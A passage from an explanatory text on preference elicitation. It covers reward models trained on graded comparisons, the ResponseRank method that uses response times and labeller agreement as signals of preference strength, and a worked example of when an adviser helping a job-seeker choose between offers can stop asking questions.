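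They trained three language models of seven or eight billion parameters on two datasets with seven grades, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better", and evaluated them on two benchmarks. The version that estimates the spacing between grades and uses the same thresholds for "better" and "worse" had the highest overall score in seven of the twelve comparisons. Methods with hand-set spacing scored highest in four.

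Predicting the grades is a more direct test of whether the model has learned strength. On 448 new examples, it predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. These figures are lower than the roughly 55% and 85% that Afsharrad and colleagues report on their validation data, but much higher than the 16.1% and 48.7% that were the best results from training a model with hand-set spacing and estimating the thresholds afterwards.

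In another test, they moved the training labels by one grade. Even with every label moved, the average score on one benchmark stayed between 0.81 and 0.85, compared with 0.84 for the original labels. They take this as evidence that the method tolerates labellers who use the scale differently. It may also mean that a model can do well on that benchmark without learning the exact grades.

### Inferring strength without asking

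An elicitor may be able to learn about strength from how long someone takes to answer, without asking more questions. People tend to choose faster when they have a strong preference. If the woman picks A over E immediately but takes a while to choose between B and C, the gap between B and C may be small. But she may also be slow because the descriptions are long or she is tired.

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, developed a way to use such signals in training reward models. It works as follows:

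1. Group the comparisons so that the signal means roughly the same thing within each group, for example by putting each labeller's answers in a separate group.
2. Rank the comparisons in each group by apparent strength. If a labeller answered one in 1.2 seconds and another in 2.3 seconds, the faster one ranks higher.
3. Add an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero at the bottom.
4. Fit a Plackett–Luce model to these rankings, using the gaps between responses in place of utilities.

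The zero at the bottom pushes the model towards a positive gap for every preferred response, and the order above it pushes the model towards larger gaps for stronger preferences. This is the method of ordering the differences, except that the order comes from response times or another signal instead of the labellers' own judgments. Only the order of the times matters, so one very slow answer has limited influence. If a group contains only one comparison, the method is equivalent to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

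Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method on simulated people whose utilities they knew. It needed only 61% to 83% of the data to match a Bradley–Terry model trained on all of it, and it estimated the relative sizes of gaps in utility more accurately. It did much worse when they shuffled the response times, so the times were informative.

The results with real labellers depended on the signal. The researchers used the MultiPref dataset, in which four people had judged each pair of responses, and tested the reward models on the RewardBench 2 benchmark.

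| Signal of strength | Result compared with Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|
| Agreement among the four labellers | 3.0 percentage points higher |
| Labellers' own statements ("slight" or "clear") | 0.6 points higher, not statistically significant |
| Response time | Poor |

Response times may have failed because labellers also had to give reasons and other ratings, which added to the time. Statements of strength may have helped little partly because the method can learn only from groups that contain both "slight" and "clear" preferences. Agreement between labellers helped most, but measuring it requires several people to judge every pair, and it isn't the same as strength of preference. RewardBench 2 tests whether a model identifies better responses, so the gain of three points doesn't show that the model correctly learned how strongly people prefer one response to another.

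The small benefit from stated strength partly supports Zintgraf and colleagues' caution. But stated values improved Whitfill and Slocum's results with labellers, and knowing the order of the gaps improved decisions in Sarabando and Dias's simulations. An adviser could first ask the job-seeker to order the improvements, and ask for numbers only if the order doesn't settle the decision.

### When to stop asking

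Braziunas and Boutilier treat questioning and deciding as a single process, in which the adviser weighs the possible improvement in the decision against the burden of another question. The adviser can stop once no answer could change the recommendation, even if some gaps are still completely unknown. For example, once the woman says she prefers C to the even gamble, she can choose between them without measuring B or D.

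An adviser can also stop when the possible improvement is too small to be worth the effort. Suppose four bound queries have put C's utility between 0.56 and 0.63, and employer A then tells her that she has a 58% chance of getting the job. Taking C could leave her at most 0.02 of utility worse off than waiting (0.58 − 0.56), while waiting could leave her up to 0.05 worse off than taking C (0.63 − 0.58). The adviser therefore recommends C, and a fifth question could raise her expected utility by at most 0.02.

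To decide whether asking is worth a minute of her time, the adviser can express the benefit in money. If she would pay €20,000 to have A instead of E, and her utility rises roughly in proportion to money over that range, the maximum benefit of 0.02 is worth about €400. If every value between 0.56 and 0.63 is equally likely, there is a two-in-seven chance that waiting is better, by 0.01 on average. The expected benefit of asking is therefore only 2/7 × 0.01 × €20,000 ≈ €57.

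That would justify another minute if she could answer reliably. But C and the 58% gamble are almost equally good to her, so her answer may be little better than a guess. If she hesitates or changes her mind when asked again, the adviser should stop asking and recommend C.

Harder questions should need a larger benefit to be chosen. Braziunas and Boutilier suggest adjusting each question type's score for how hard it is to answer. If a bound query takes twice as much effort to answer as a comparison, the adviser could halve its score before choosing between them.

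The benefit also depends on how often someone will use the answers. Hui and Boutilier measured all 18 outcomes because they wanted models of users' preferences that software could apply repeatedly when deciding whether to offer help. For a program that makes hundreds of such decisions, half an hour of questions may be worthwhile. The woman is choosing a job once, so one bound query may be enough.
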